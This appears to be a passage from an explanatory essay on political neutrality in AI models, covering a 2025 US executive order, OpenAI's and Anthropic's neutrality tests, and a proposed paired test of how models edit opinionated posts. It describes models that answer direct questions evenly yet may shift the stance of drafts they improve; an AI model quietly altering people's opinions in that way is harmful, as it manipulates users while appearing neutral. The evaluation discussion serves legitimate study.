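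A US executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It does not regulate the models companies offer to the public, though a company might adjust those models to keep government customers.

The order bars developers from "intentionally" encoding partisan judgements in a model's output. Like the EU's ban on manipulation, this wording fits prompted bias much better than latent bias. Any legal duty of neutrality is also difficult because the government has to decide what neutral means. This order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideology that distorts AI, and a different government might choose the opposite example.

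Developers have published their own neutrality tests. In its October 2025 test, OpenAI asked its models about 500 questions on 100 topics, in neutral and politically charged wordings, and checked the answers for signs of bias such as presenting only one side. In its November 2025 test, Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of prompts that made matching requests from opposing political positions, and checked whether the model helped both sides equally well.

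Anthropic's test covered requests to write something, such as a persuasive essay, as well as direct questions. But both tests centre on text that a model produces from a prompt. Neither measures whether the position of a person's draft changes when a model improves it, or compares an article with its summary. A good score may therefore be a poor guide to how a model edits, as models' stated opinions on atheism were in the audit by Tsirtsis and colleagues.

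The paired design would be easy to adapt. A developer could give its model equally forceful posts for and against gun control, ask it to improve both, and have human readers judge how much the opinion in each post had changed. If the post against gun control became milder and the post for it became stronger, the model would have failed, even if its answers to direct questions were balanced. The same test would work for summaries, using matching pairs of news articles.
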